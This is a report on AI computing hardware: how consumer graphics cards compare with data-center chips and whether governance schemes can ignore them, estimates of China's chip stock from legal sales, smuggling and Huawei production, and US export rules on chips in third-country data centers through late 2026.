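Most cards have too little memory for the more capable open models. Steam, an online shop for PC games, surveys its customers' computers. Kundu's *Nvidia dominates discrete GPU market with 92% share* reports that the most common separate graphics card in November 2025 was Nvidia's RTX 3060, at 4.33 percent. The most common card of Nvidia's newest generation was the RTX 5070, at 2.23 percent. Both usually have 12 gigabytes of memory. The RTX 5090, the top gaming card, has 32 gigabytes and belongs to the same generation as the 5070, so its share must have been below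 2.23 percent. Only a few types of older gaming card have 24 gigabytes. For all these large-memory cards combined, 3 percent seems a reasonable guess.

An RTX 3060 has about 5% of an H100's peak 8-bit speed, and an RTX 5070 has about 12%. The large-memory cards range from about 14% to 42%.

| Assumption or result | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working desktop cards | 115 million | 175 million | 200 million |
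| Average speed, in H100-equivalents | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| **All cards, in H100-equivalents** | **5.8 million** | **14 million** | **24 million** |
| Share with at least 24 GB of memory | 1% | 3% | 6% |
| Average speed of those cards, in H100-equivalents | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| **Large-memory cards, in H100-equivalents** | **0.3 million** | **1.6 million** | **4.2 million** |

The middle estimate for all gaming cards is about a quarter of the data-center stock, if that stock reaches 53 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026. The large-memory cards come to 3 percent of the stock, which is more than twice Epoch AI's median estimate for all the chips smuggled into China through 2025. The table leaves out laptop GPUs because most are slower and have less memory, although Nvidia shipped about 6.1 million of them in the second quarter of 2026 alone.

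Gaming cards compare better with AI chips on memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its own memory. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the total for the world's AI chips at 70 million terabytes per second in March 2026. If the average gaming card has 0.4 terabytes per second, 175 million cards would match that total.

Gaming and workstation cards' share is likely to shrink. Jon Peddie Research expects yearly shipments to fall to 33.6 million by 2028, partly because AI companies' demand for memory has made gaming cards more expensive. IT之家 reports that in the third quarter of 2026, shipments of desktop cards fell by 9.9 percent while those of data-center boards rose by 29 percent.

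### How a gaming card compares with a data-center chip

Nvidia's specifications give the following peak figures for the RTX 5090, the H100 and the B300, a current data-center chip:

| | RTX 5090 | H100 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit operations per second | 838 trillion | 1,979 trillion | about 4,500 trillion |
| Memory | 32 GB | 80 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth, per second | 1.8 TB | 3.35 TB | 8 TB |
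| Link to other chips, both directions, per second | 0.13 TB | 0.9 TB | 1.8 TB |
| Maximum power | 575 W | 700 W | up to 1,400 W |

The gaming card is good value for arithmetic. It has about 42% of an H100's peak speed, and in 2025 it cost less than $2,500, about a tenth of the H100's price. It does only about half as much work per watt, which matters more to a company with thousands of chips than to someone with one.

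The 0.42 figure overstates the RTX 5090's speed relative to an H100 in training. Training usually adds up the results of 8-bit calculations in a more precise format, which halves the card's speed to about a fifth of an H100's. Memory is a bigger obstacle. A common training method uses about 16 bytes per weight to store the weight, its latest change and running averages of earlier changes, so a 32-gigabyte card can train at most about 2 billion weights by itself. Larger models need several cards, but Nvidia's newer gaming cards lack the fast direct links of its data-center chips and exchange data more slowly through the rest of the computer.

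Adapting a finished model is easier than training one from scratch. Some methods leave the original weights unchanged and train only a small set of extra ones, so a gaming card can adapt a model that it could never have trained.

Inference depends mainly on memory and memory bandwidth. The model has to fit in memory, and the card has to read every weight the model uses to produce each token (a word or part of a word). Compressed to about 4 bits per weight, a model with 27 billion weights takes up about 14.6 gigabytes. An RTX 4090, the previous top card, reads about 1,000 gigabytes per second, so it can produce at most about 69 tokens per second for one user. Links between cards matter much less for inference, because two cards that share a model exchange only small intermediate results.

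### What a single card can run

Epoch AI calculated in August 2025 how large a model fits on one card. It allowed about 0.54 bytes per weight, 2 gibibytes for other software needs, and 6.6 gibibytes for the cache in which a model stores its work on the current conversation. (A gibibyte is about 7 percent larger than a gigabyte.) That leaves room for about 27 billion weights on an RTX 4090 and about 40 billion on an RTX 5090.

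Those limits assume a conversation of about 8,000 tokens. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps, can average 20,000 tokens per answer, and the cache then grows to about 15 gibibytes. By the same formula, an RTX 5090 could then hold only about 25 billion weights and an RTX 4090 about 11 billion. Developers can shrink the cache, however, so these lower limits don't apply to every model.

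Epoch AI then compared the best models that fit on one card with the best models of any kind. The average delay depended on the test:

| Test | Average delay |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combination of several tests | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro, questions on many academic subjects | 7.3 months |
| GPQA-Diamond, difficult science questions | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena, ratings from users comparing answers | 12.4 months |

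For example, EXAONE 4.0 32B, from the South Korean company LG, scored 74 percent on GPQA-Diamond in July 2025. OpenAI's o1, which no home computer could run, had scored 75 percent seven months earlier. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular tests, so the delay in everyday use may be somewhat longer. The delay is longest in the users' ratings, which fits that warning.

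Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists studies up to late October 2026, but none gives a newer estimate for single cards. Its 2026 figure of four months is for open models of any size, many of which need several data-center chips.

Single-card models have continued to improve, though. The blog Intelligibberish (2026) lists seven recent ones that ran on an RTX 4090 in May 2026. Qwen 3.6 27B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, produced about 30 to 40 tokens per second, roughly half the theoretical maximum. A related model with 35 billion weights was about three times as fast because it uses only about 3 billion of them for each token. All 35 billion must still be kept in memory, however, and memory limits which models can run on the card. The blog dropped DeepSeek V4-Flash from its list because that model needs at least 33 gigabytes, more than the card has. The blog is little known and its speeds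 are approximate, but the overall pattern matches the memory calculations.

### Export rules for gaming cards

When the United States tightened its chip controls in October 2023, it used a measure called total processing performance. This is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 scores about 15,800. The rule exempted chips that scored below 4,800 and were not designed or marketed for data centers, so it did not cover most gaming cards.

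The RTX 4090 scored about 5,300. The controls barred its export to China from November 17, 2023, according to AleksandarK in *China Circumvents US Restrictions, Still Acquiring NVIDIA GPUs*. Nvidia responded by selling Chinese customers a slower version, the RTX 4090 D, which scored about 4,700. It did so even though Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, had warned that if a company redesigned a chip around the limit so that China could use it for AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day", as PC Gamer reported.

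Nvidia did much the same in 2025. The RTX 5090 scores about 6,700, and its Chinese version, the RTX 5090 D, about 4,750. Later that year Nvidia released another Chinese version, with 24 gigabytes of slower memory. But Washington now lets Chinese customers buy the H200 under certain conditions, and that chip is more than twice as fast as an RTX 5090 and has over four times the memory. Holding gaming cards to the 2023 limit does little to slow a Chinese company that can buy H200s.

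A fixed limit applies to more consumer products over time because gaming cards keep getting faster. Nvidia's top gaming card scored about 2,300 in 2020, less than half the limit, and about 6,700 in 2025. The RTX 5080, one step below the top, scores about 3,600, so a successor that is a third faster will reach the limit. Some of the increase comes from gaming itself, since cards now use AI to sharpen images and generate extra frames. As more gaming cards exceed the limit, regulators have to either raise it, which also lets through better AI chips, or require licences for ordinary gaming products.

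Designers have also added circuits for AI arithmetic to central processors. CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, gives two reasons: moving data between a processor and separate AI chips causes delays, and programs that use both are harder to write. Export controls have begun to cover some of these processors.

### Whether control can ignore home computers

*Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes gaming cards as potential substitutes for data-center GPUs. If they are good enough substitutes, any scheme that controls only data-center chips has a gap. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI treaties, leaves consumer GPUs to later work. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as an open question how likely these cards are to matter if governments halt AI development.

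In *Part III*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose AI chips with a built-in processor that can prove to outsiders how the chip is being used. They argue that governments could probably exempt consumer cards. They think it will probably never be feasible to train models that are very powerful for their time across a large number of home computers. Home internet connections are thousands of times slower than the links in a data center.

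Somebody could instead buy gaming cards in bulk and put them in one building. Aarne and Petrie reply that inspectors and intelligence agencies would probably notice a state or a large company doing this, and that too few cards exist for a very large stockpile. If each RTX 5090 counts as about a fifth of an H100, matching Colossus 1 would take about 1.4 million of them, more than a quarter of all the large-memory cards in the middle estimate. Their argument therefore holds for the largest training runs, but it is weaker for smaller ones. Matching the 10,000 H100s of the GPT-4 example would take only about 48,000 cards. If 3 percent of new cards have enough memory, that is about a seventh of one quarter's supply of suitable cards, and a patient buyer could spread the purchases over two years. Slow links between the cards would make the cluster less useful than the number of cards suggests.

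Aarne and Petrie still favor some precautions. Governments could ask distributors to document that a random sample of cards went to ordinary customers. A small tax on fast networking features could encourage manufacturers to sell cards that are hard to combine. Game consoles already make it difficult to run other software.

They accept that malicious people could use gaming cards to run or adapt models, but expect that these people won't have access to the weights of powerful ones. That isn't a safe assumption while developers publish models that fit on one card and match the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. They add that recalling cards already sold would be impractical, so restricting new ones would barely hinder someone who needs only a few. They would leave the misuse of gaming cards to the police and intelligence agencies.

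The disagreement is partly about goals. Aarne and Petrie think it is enough to govern whichever AI systems are most advanced at the time, and governments can largely ignore home computers if that is the goal. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also concludes that inspectors could exclude most GPUs not meant for data centers, but warns that better distributed training methods might make small clusters useful for large training runs.

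Scher and colleagues want to keep AI below a fixed level of capability, and they expect consumer computers to become dangerous eventually if algorithms keep improving. At 40 percent of its peak 16-bit speed, one RTX 5090 would need about 380 years to perform the 10^24 operations that their treaty forbids. If the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, then in about five and a half years the same card could train an equally capable model in one year. If it falls tenfold each year, the card would reach that point in about two and a half years. These estimates cover only arithmetic, and the card's memory would rule out training any model with more than about 2 billion weights.

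Monitoring only data centers would then not be enough. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers, and say that even if they could, it is "certainly not morally desirable to do so". To find a handful of dangerous projects, governments would have to watch what well over a hundred million people do on machines they mostly use for games.

They would restrict research on better algorithms instead. They admit that this is controversial and normally a bad idea, but it would directly affect far fewer people, since they estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands have the skills to contribute. A research ban would have to come early, because nobody could withdraw methods already published. It also wouldn't stop gaming cards from getting faster. Nvidia's top card in 2025 was about three times as fast as its top card in 2020.

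## Chips already in China

China is the main target of American export controls. Estimates from several research groups suggest that it held AI chips equivalent to about 1.9 million H100s at the end of 2025, a little under a tenth of the world total.

| Part of the stock | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| Nvidia chips bought before October 2022 | about 0.07 million |
| A800 and H800, sold legally until late 2023 | about 0.23 million |
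| H20, sold legally from 2024 | 0.22 million |
| Smuggled chips | 0.66 million (0.29–1.6 million) |
| Huawei and Cambricon chips | about 0.67 million |
| **Total** | **about 1.9 million** |

The H20 and smuggling figures come from Epoch AI, whose figures also imply a total of about 1.2 million for all the chips China bought legally or made itself. The figure for Chinese chips comes from multiplying the production estimates given earlier by each chip's speed, counting Huawei's Ascend 910C as two 910Bs.

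The first two rows are the least certain because they split what remains of the 1.2 million. Nvidia told investors in late 2023 that China and other restricted destinations had regularly provided 20 to 25 percent of its data-center revenue. Applying that share to the 0.3 million H100-equivalents on record by the end of 2022 gives about 0.07 million, though the true figure could be twice that because the early records are incomplete.

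### Weaker chips made for the Chinese market

The October 2022 rule covered chips that combined fast arithmetic with fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which matched the A100 and H100 in arithmetic but exchanged data with other chips more slowly. A year later, Washington tightened the rule to stop companies from designing chips just below its limits (Reuters, *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules to stop them*, 2026).

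Nvidia's next model for China, the H20, has about 15 percent of an H100's peak arithmetic speed. Chinese customers imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the US government halted sales in April 2025. At that speed, Epoch AI's figure of 220,000 H100-equivalents equals about 1.5 million H20s.

Counting H20s in H100-equivalents understates their usefulness, because they are good for running large models even though they are poor for training them. Inference depends mainly on how fast a chip can read its own memory, and an H20 can read about 4 terabytes per second, compared with 3.35 for an H100. By memory bandwidth, China's H20s match about 1.75 million H100s.

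Washington reversed the H20 ban after three months, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Chinese regulators then summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the chip, and the government barred state-funded data centers from using foreign accelerators, as Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) reports.

### Smuggled chips

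Grunewald and Fist of CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Their model used press investigations to estimate how many sellers operated in China and how many chips each one handled. Sellers' listings implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s that December, but Grunewald and Fist call those data patchy and probably unreliable. Scher and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million H100s.

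Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025 combines two methods. One starts with indictments and press reports about chips that left legitimate supply chains. These allegations cover about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases account for nearly 90 percent of that:

- US prosecutors accuse people associated with the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of hardware, or about 141,000 H100-equivalents. The indictment states explicitly only that servers worth $510 million reached China.
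- Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at its sites. The missing 50,000 come to about 111,000 H100-equivalents, and it isn't known that they went to China.

Epoch AI discounts the number of chips in these allegations, then scales up the result to account for undetected smuggling. To simplify the calculation, suppose that three quarters of the Supermicro chips, half of the missing Megaspeed chips and all the others reached China. Subtracting a further 20 percent for inaccurate reports leaves about 150,000 H100-equivalents. If investigators detect a quarter of all smuggling, the total is about 600,000, close to the 530,000 that Epoch AI gets from its full simulation.

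Most of the uncertainty comes from the detection rate. The simplified calculation gives 1.5 million if the rate is 10 percent and 190,000 if it is 80 percent. Epoch AI considers that range plausible. It bases its middle value of 25 percent partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may not be much like chip smuggling.

The other method multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each handles, then adds chips that bypass these sellers, for a total of 700,000. The two estimates roughly agree, which is encouraging, but both methods rely on some of the same press reports. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reaches a similar result, but it isn't much of a check because its smuggling estimate started from the CNAS figure.

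Customs records offer more independent evidence. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. Selling restricted chips isn't illegal inside China, so an importer there has less reason to hide them than an exporter does. At the price per unit of computing power in the Supermicro case, the gap would correspond to about 180,000 H100-equivalents. However, some of the servers may have been ordinary, and some of the shipments may also appear among the known cases.

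Smuggling seems to have continued in 2026. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, writes that smuggled chips and chips rented abroad probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. The Institute for Progress estimates that rented chips supply 24 percent of the total, according to Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* (2026). If that is right, smuggled chips provide about a third of the computing power physically in China.

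### Chinese-made chips

Huawei produces a small fraction of the computing power that Nvidia does, and most forecasts show that fraction shrinking. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) puts Huawei's capacity at 5.3 percent of Nvidia's in 2025 and cites a forecast of 2.2 percent for 2027. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the share at less than 4 percent for 2026 and says it could fall to around 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory chips.

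Estimates of Huawei's 2026 output differ by a factor of several:

| Basis | Huawei's 2026 output, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Institute for Progress, 62,000–160,000 B300-equivalents | 0.14–0.36 million |
| Leaked transcript, about 750,000 chips | about 0.5 million, if each matches a 910C |
| Epoch AI, under 4 percent of Nvidia's output | under 0.8 million |

The first estimate comes from testimony published by the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank. The last estimate assumes that Nvidia supplies 60 percent of the roughly 33 million H100-equivalents sold in 2026. Tom's Hardware reported the transcript, supposedly of a private meeting between investors and Liang Wenfeng, founder of the AI company DeepSeek. In it, Liang says he wanted 200,000 Huawei chips to train a leading model and got 16,000. DeepSeek hasn't confirmed that it is real.

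Memory could become less of an obstacle to Huawei's chip production. Chinese manufacturers already make an older type of the fast memory that AI chips need and planned to ship a newer one by 2026, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*. Huawei could then finish more chips, but it would still have to produce many times as much computing power to keep its share from falling as Nvidia's output grows.

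### The H200 licences

President Trump said in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. In January 2026, the Commerce Department replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review. The rule caps shipments to China and Macau at half the volume sold to American customers for domestic use and requires the chips to pass independent testing in the United States, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

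Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had argued that keeping American companies out of China helps their Chinese competitors. The strongest argument against the sales is Huawei's low output. If China can make few chips of its own, even imported chips only slightly better than Huawei's best add a lot to what Chinese developers can do.

Licences have been a poor guide to deliveries:

| Date in 2026 | Licences and deliveries |
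|---|---|
| May | Washington has cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, but Nvidia has delivered none |
| July | A US official says only a "very small quantity" has reached mainland China and Hong Kong |
| August | ByteDance and Tencent have each received about 10,000 |
| Early November | Several large internet companies have about 10,000 each, and another 600,000 are reportedly in Hong Kong |
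| November 17 | Nvidia says it has stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips, including the H200, to China |

The May figures come from Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. The July statement comes from Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026), and the early November figures come from CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Reuters reports, citing congressional data, that Washington approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. Beijing, which approves each purchase separately, let in only a small fraction of them.

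The reported stockpile of 600,000 chips in Hong Kong is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* (2026). If an H200 costs at least as much as the average H100, about $25,000, that revenue covers at most 96,000 chips. Earlier sales can't easily explain the other half a million, because the July statement also covered Hong Kong. Nvidia's China figure may leave out chips sold through intermediaries, or the two unnamed people behind the 600,000 figure may be wrong. The revenue is consistent with several deliveries of 10,000 chips to the mainland.

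If the stockpile is real, its computing power nearly equals Epoch AI's median estimate for all chips smuggled through 2025. American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so the United States has already given up its best chance to deny China those chips.

Nvidia hasn't said why it stopped shipping or for how long. Its board had just removed Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, but he has since returned as chief executive, according to ChinaTalk. Sales of weaker products may matter more. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with the export rules, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. If each card scores just under the 4,800 limit for gaming cards, the orders would total about 0.9 million H100-equivalents. These are orders rather than deliveries, and Beijing could refuse them too.

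### China's share of world capacity

China's stock has grown under the controls, but its share of the world total has fallen:

| End of | China's stock, in H100-equivalents | World stock | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about 0.3 million | 1.6 million | 19% |
| 2024 | about 0.7 million | 6.7 million | 10% |
| 2025 | about 1.9 million | 20 million | 9% |

The 2024 figure assumes that Nvidia legally sold a million chips to China that year, nearly all of them H20s, and that Huawei made 200,000 Ascend 910Bs. Both numbers come from Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, which says the legal sales also included H800s.

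Most of the fall came in 2024, when American companies were buying H100s in huge numbers and the best chip legally for sale in China was the H20. If smuggling through 2025 was at the top of Epoch AI's range, China's share at the end of that year was about 14 percent, below the 2023 figure. The 19 percent is the least certain number in the table because it was calculated as a remainder, but it is probably about right, since China accounted for 20 to 25 percent of Nvidia's revenue.

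ChinaTalk estimated in April 2026 that China had access to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. More than a third of that was rented abroad, which leaves at most about 1.9 million in China, in line with this report's total. A second ChinaTalk analysis estimated how much computing power China's AI services needed and also got about 2.8 million. Its author says it involved a good deal of guesswork and that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

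China's stock at the end of 2026 is less certain. If smugglers bring in as much as in 2025, Huawei makes 0.5 million H100-equivalents, and about 0.1 million H200s arrive, China would have about 3 million H100-equivalents, or 6 percent of a world stock of 53 million. Adding the reported Hong Kong stockpile and the entire graphics card order would raise its share to between 8 and 9 percent.

ChinaTalk's newer model gives a somewhat higher estimate. It puts rented clusters suitable for advanced training at about 1.2 million H100-equivalents in November 2026, and all rented computing power at about a fifth of China's supply. Those figures imply at least 4.8 million H100-equivalents inside China, or about 10 percent of the world's capacity at the time. So China's share may have kept falling in 2026 or stayed about the same.

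### The leak rate

Dividing the smuggling estimates by the computing power sold worldwide each year gives a leak rate:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| World sales, in H100-equivalents | 5.1 million | 13.3 million |
| Smuggled, by Epoch AI's median | 159,000 | 480,000 |
| **Leak rate** | **3.1%** | **3.6%** |
| Leak rate across Epoch AI's 90 percent range | 1.3–8.2% | 1.4–9.7% |

Smuggled chips made up 2.0 percent of the industry's production in 2024 by the CNAS estimate, and 2.3 percent in 2025 by ChinaTalk's. Smuggling tripled in a year, but its share of production did not clearly increase. Smugglers also moved to better hardware, and Epoch AI thinks about half of the chips they brought in during 2025 were Blackwells.

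The leak rate is higher if it covers all the new hardware that Washington can't take back. Adding Chinese-made chips to the smuggled ones brings the average for 2024 and 2025 to about 7 percent, and adding the H20s as well brings it to more than 8 percent. By the dilution formula, the share of the world's chips in China and beyond Washington's reach should settle near that level. The share was already close, at about 9 percent, at the end of 2025, which may be why it has stopped falling quickly.

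Chip failures won't shrink China's stock if chips keep leaking in at anything like the present rate. At the growth and failure rates used earlier, the stock would shrink only if less than about 0.4 percent of new production were added to it, and smuggling alone adds about nine times that share.

### Whether the controls are working

China's stock grew about sixfold in the two years to the end of 2025, which is the best evidence that the controls are failing. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* argues that export controls have rarely stopped technology from spreading in the long run, and that the gap they create is unlikely to last. ChinaTalk reports an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which finds signs that six leading models from four Chinese developers used Blackwell chips. These chips are banned, so the developers could only have rented or smuggled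 them.

But world capacity grew about twelvefold over the same two years, and CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) says the controls have left China with "a large and growing deficit in computing power". Prices suggest that Chinese buyers feel the shortage. By late October 2026, sellers in China were asking over $900,000 for a server with eight H200s, or more than $110,000 per chip. That was about three times the price a year earlier.

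If the aim is to keep Chinese developers behind American ones, China's falling share is the better measure, and by that measure the controls look effective. With a 19 percent share at the end of 2025, China would have had about 3.8 million H100-equivalents, twice what it actually had. But the controls didn't cause all of that difference. American companies increased their AI spending so quickly that China's share would probably have fallen anyway, and Beijing turned away H20s and H200s that Washington was willing to let it buy.

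If the aim is to deny China a particular capability, the absolute amount of computing power it has matters, and the controls came too late to prevent anything on the scale of GPT-4. China's stock of chips at the end of 2025 had the computing power of about 190 clusters like the one in the GPT-4 example. Its smuggled chips alone could have supplied 66 such clusters.

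## Control over chips in third-country data centers

The US government can do little about chips in China, but it has more influence over chips in third countries such as the United Arab Emirates and Malaysia, which neither export the chips nor are the main target of the controls. Countries other than the United States and China received roughly 18 percent of the AI computing power supplied since 2022. That share of the world stock at the end of 2025 would be about 3.6 million H100-equivalents, nearly twice what China had.

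Some of the AI hardware in third-country data centers belongs to close allies, whose purchases the United States barely restricts. The Gulf states and Southeast Asia are harder cases. Companies there have built large data centers quickly and often do business with China.

### From the Diffusion Framework to the November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the US Commerce Department's export controls, extended its chip licensing to 43 countries in October 2023, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). These included the Gulf states but not Malaysia or Singapore.

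In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued a much broader rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the rule's three tiers. The 18 closest US allies could buy chips freely. China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes could buy none. Each remaining country could import up to 49,901 H100-equivalents in total through 2027. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year per buyer didn't count toward that cap.

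A company in a capped country could install up to about 320,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2027 if it met strict security standards. American cloud companies could get a single authorization to build almost anywhere, but they had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States and no more than 7 percent in any one capped country. They also had to meet 19 requirements on matters such as reporting chip locations, vetting staff and disposing of old hardware. Many of these duties would have continued as long as the chips were in use.

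The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the framework and began making deals with individual governments. It reached a framework agreement with the United Arab Emirates that month and signed a memorandum on AI with Saudi Arabia six months later, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026). In July 2026, it gave the UAE much freer access to chips.

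In November, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally repealed the Diffusion Framework and restricted Chinese companies' rental of chips abroad. It also required licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent company in the United States.

Congress is considering further measures. In early December 2026 the main rules and bills stood as follows:

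| Measure | Status | What it does or would do |
|---|---|---|
| Remote-access rule | In force since November 19, 2026, with public comments open until January 2027 | Requires licences for chips that serve Chinese companies remotely on a large scale |
| Licence-free access for two UAE companies | Due to end on April 6, 2027 | Lets G42 and Core42 buy advanced chips freely |
| Remote Access Security Act | Passed the House 369–22 in January 2026, but not the Senate | Would give BIS explicit power over remote access |
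| Chip Security Act | Under negotiation for the annual defense bill | Would require a way to verify whether exported chips have been diverted |
| Stop Stealing Our Chips Act | Passed the Senate, but not yet law | Would reward people who report smuggling |

On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott backed including a group of the chip bills in the defense bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

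### Licence conditions and re-export rules

BIS can set conditions when it licenses a shipment, and revoke the licence if the buyer breaks them. Revoking it stops further deliveries but doesn't switch off chips that have already arrived.

American export law also still applies to a chip after delivery. An owner in Malaysia needs permission from BIS to send a restricted chip to China, and now also to transfer it to another Malaysian company. These rules apply even if the chip has been built into a foreign server. If the owner transfers the chip without permission, BIS can seek fines or put the company on the Entity List, which restricts its purchases of American technology. These penalties matter to an established cloud company, but a shell company set up for one purchase has little to lose.

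The November rule goes further by treating a change of use as a transfer. Suppose a data center in Thailand legally imports 2,000 H100s for local customers, then rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese AI developer. The operator now needs American permission, even though no chip has moved. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) confirms that the rule can apply in this way to chips already installed abroad.

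BIS may not have the legal authority to restrict remote access to advanced AI chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's briefing, notes that BIS used to advise that export rules did not cover providing computing power as a service, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought a new law was necessary. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026) notes that cloud companies had relied on the older interpretation for nearly twenty years.

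BIS now also says that some large rental arrangements were already illegal. Since 2023, its rules have required a licence for chips exported "for an entity" headquartered in China. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS interprets that phrase to include a data center where a Chinese company remotely uses more than half of the computing power. BIS wants companies that broke the rule to report themselves. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) treats this interpretation as a surprising change in the meaning of an old rule. If a court agreed, BIS would lose much of its claim over past rentals, but the threat of penalties may make operators cautious in the meantime.

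### Audits and reports

BIS can't enforce conditions on use if it doesn't know where the chips are or who is using them. For the five newly restricted countries, suppliers that use the exemption for American-owned recipients must file monthly reports. These identify the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, the quantity and the date of the transaction. The reports record first deliveries well, but they don't show whether the chips are still at the destination a year later.

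An inspector can check the chips in a data center directly, if the host country and the operator allow it. BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE who works with local authorities against smuggling networks. One officer could check a few large data centers but would have trouble tracing thousands of resold servers.

The Chip Security Act would require a security mechanism for exported chips within a year of becoming law. The Commerce Department would choose the mechanism, which could be a periodic inspection, a company's own attestation or a signal that confirms the chip's location. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia's representatives privately told Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, that the company could track its chips. Nvidia's trade association had called the bill's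 requirements "potentially infeasible".

Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that periodic inspections need not be unannounced, so an owner could move incriminating hardware before the inspectors arrive. Rehman has no legal training, but the passage quoted from the bill supports the point. The same passage covers chips that companies export or transfer, so the requirement probably wouldn't apply to an installed chip that stays with its owner.

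Employees could reveal violations that inspectors miss. Under the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a whistleblower whose information led to a successful case would receive between 10 and 30 percent of the fines collected, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. If a $50 million fine were collected, the whistleblower would receive at least $5 million. That might persuade a technician who knows that servers have disappeared to report it, but the reward is worth little if the company has no money that American authorities can reach.

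### Data centers owned by American companies

When Microsoft or Amazon owns the chips, the US government can order a company it already regulates at home to disconnect a customer, hand over records or stop an expansion. A foreign owner can refuse such an order if it is willing to lose American business, but an American company that refused would risk its main operations.

Both the July and November rules favor American owners. The July rule let eight American companies, including Microsoft and OpenAI, equip their UAE data centers without individual licences. The November rule exempts American operators in the other five countries, but only from the licence that those countries now require. They still need permission to serve large Chinese customers.

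American ownership offers less protection if the host government turns hostile, since local police can enter the data center. War can also end an owner's control. Strikes in March 2026 damaged two of Amazon's data center zones in the UAE, and in September Amazon said it couldn't restore access to data held only in one of them.

Host countries have their own reasons to prefer local ownership. Jesse Marks, who runs the consultancy Rihla Research & Advisory, told EnterpriseAM that whoever controls a data center can in theory see what runs inside it. A government that wants to protect its tax records or banks from foreign surveillance may want its own chips, even if it does not plan to break American rules.

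### Renting chips to Chinese companies

Malaysia became a popular place for Chinese companies to rent chips they couldn't import. CSIS cites projections that Malaysia's data center capacity would grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027, and that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, would lease 628 megawatts. At about 1.25 kilowatts per H100, that much power could run half a million H100s before allowing for cooling. The real number is probably much smaller, because ByteDance also needs ordinary servers.

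The November rule's limit for one data center or a linked group is about 750 H100s. That equals about 200 of Nvidia's newer GB300s, by the conversion CSIS used for the Diffusion Framework.

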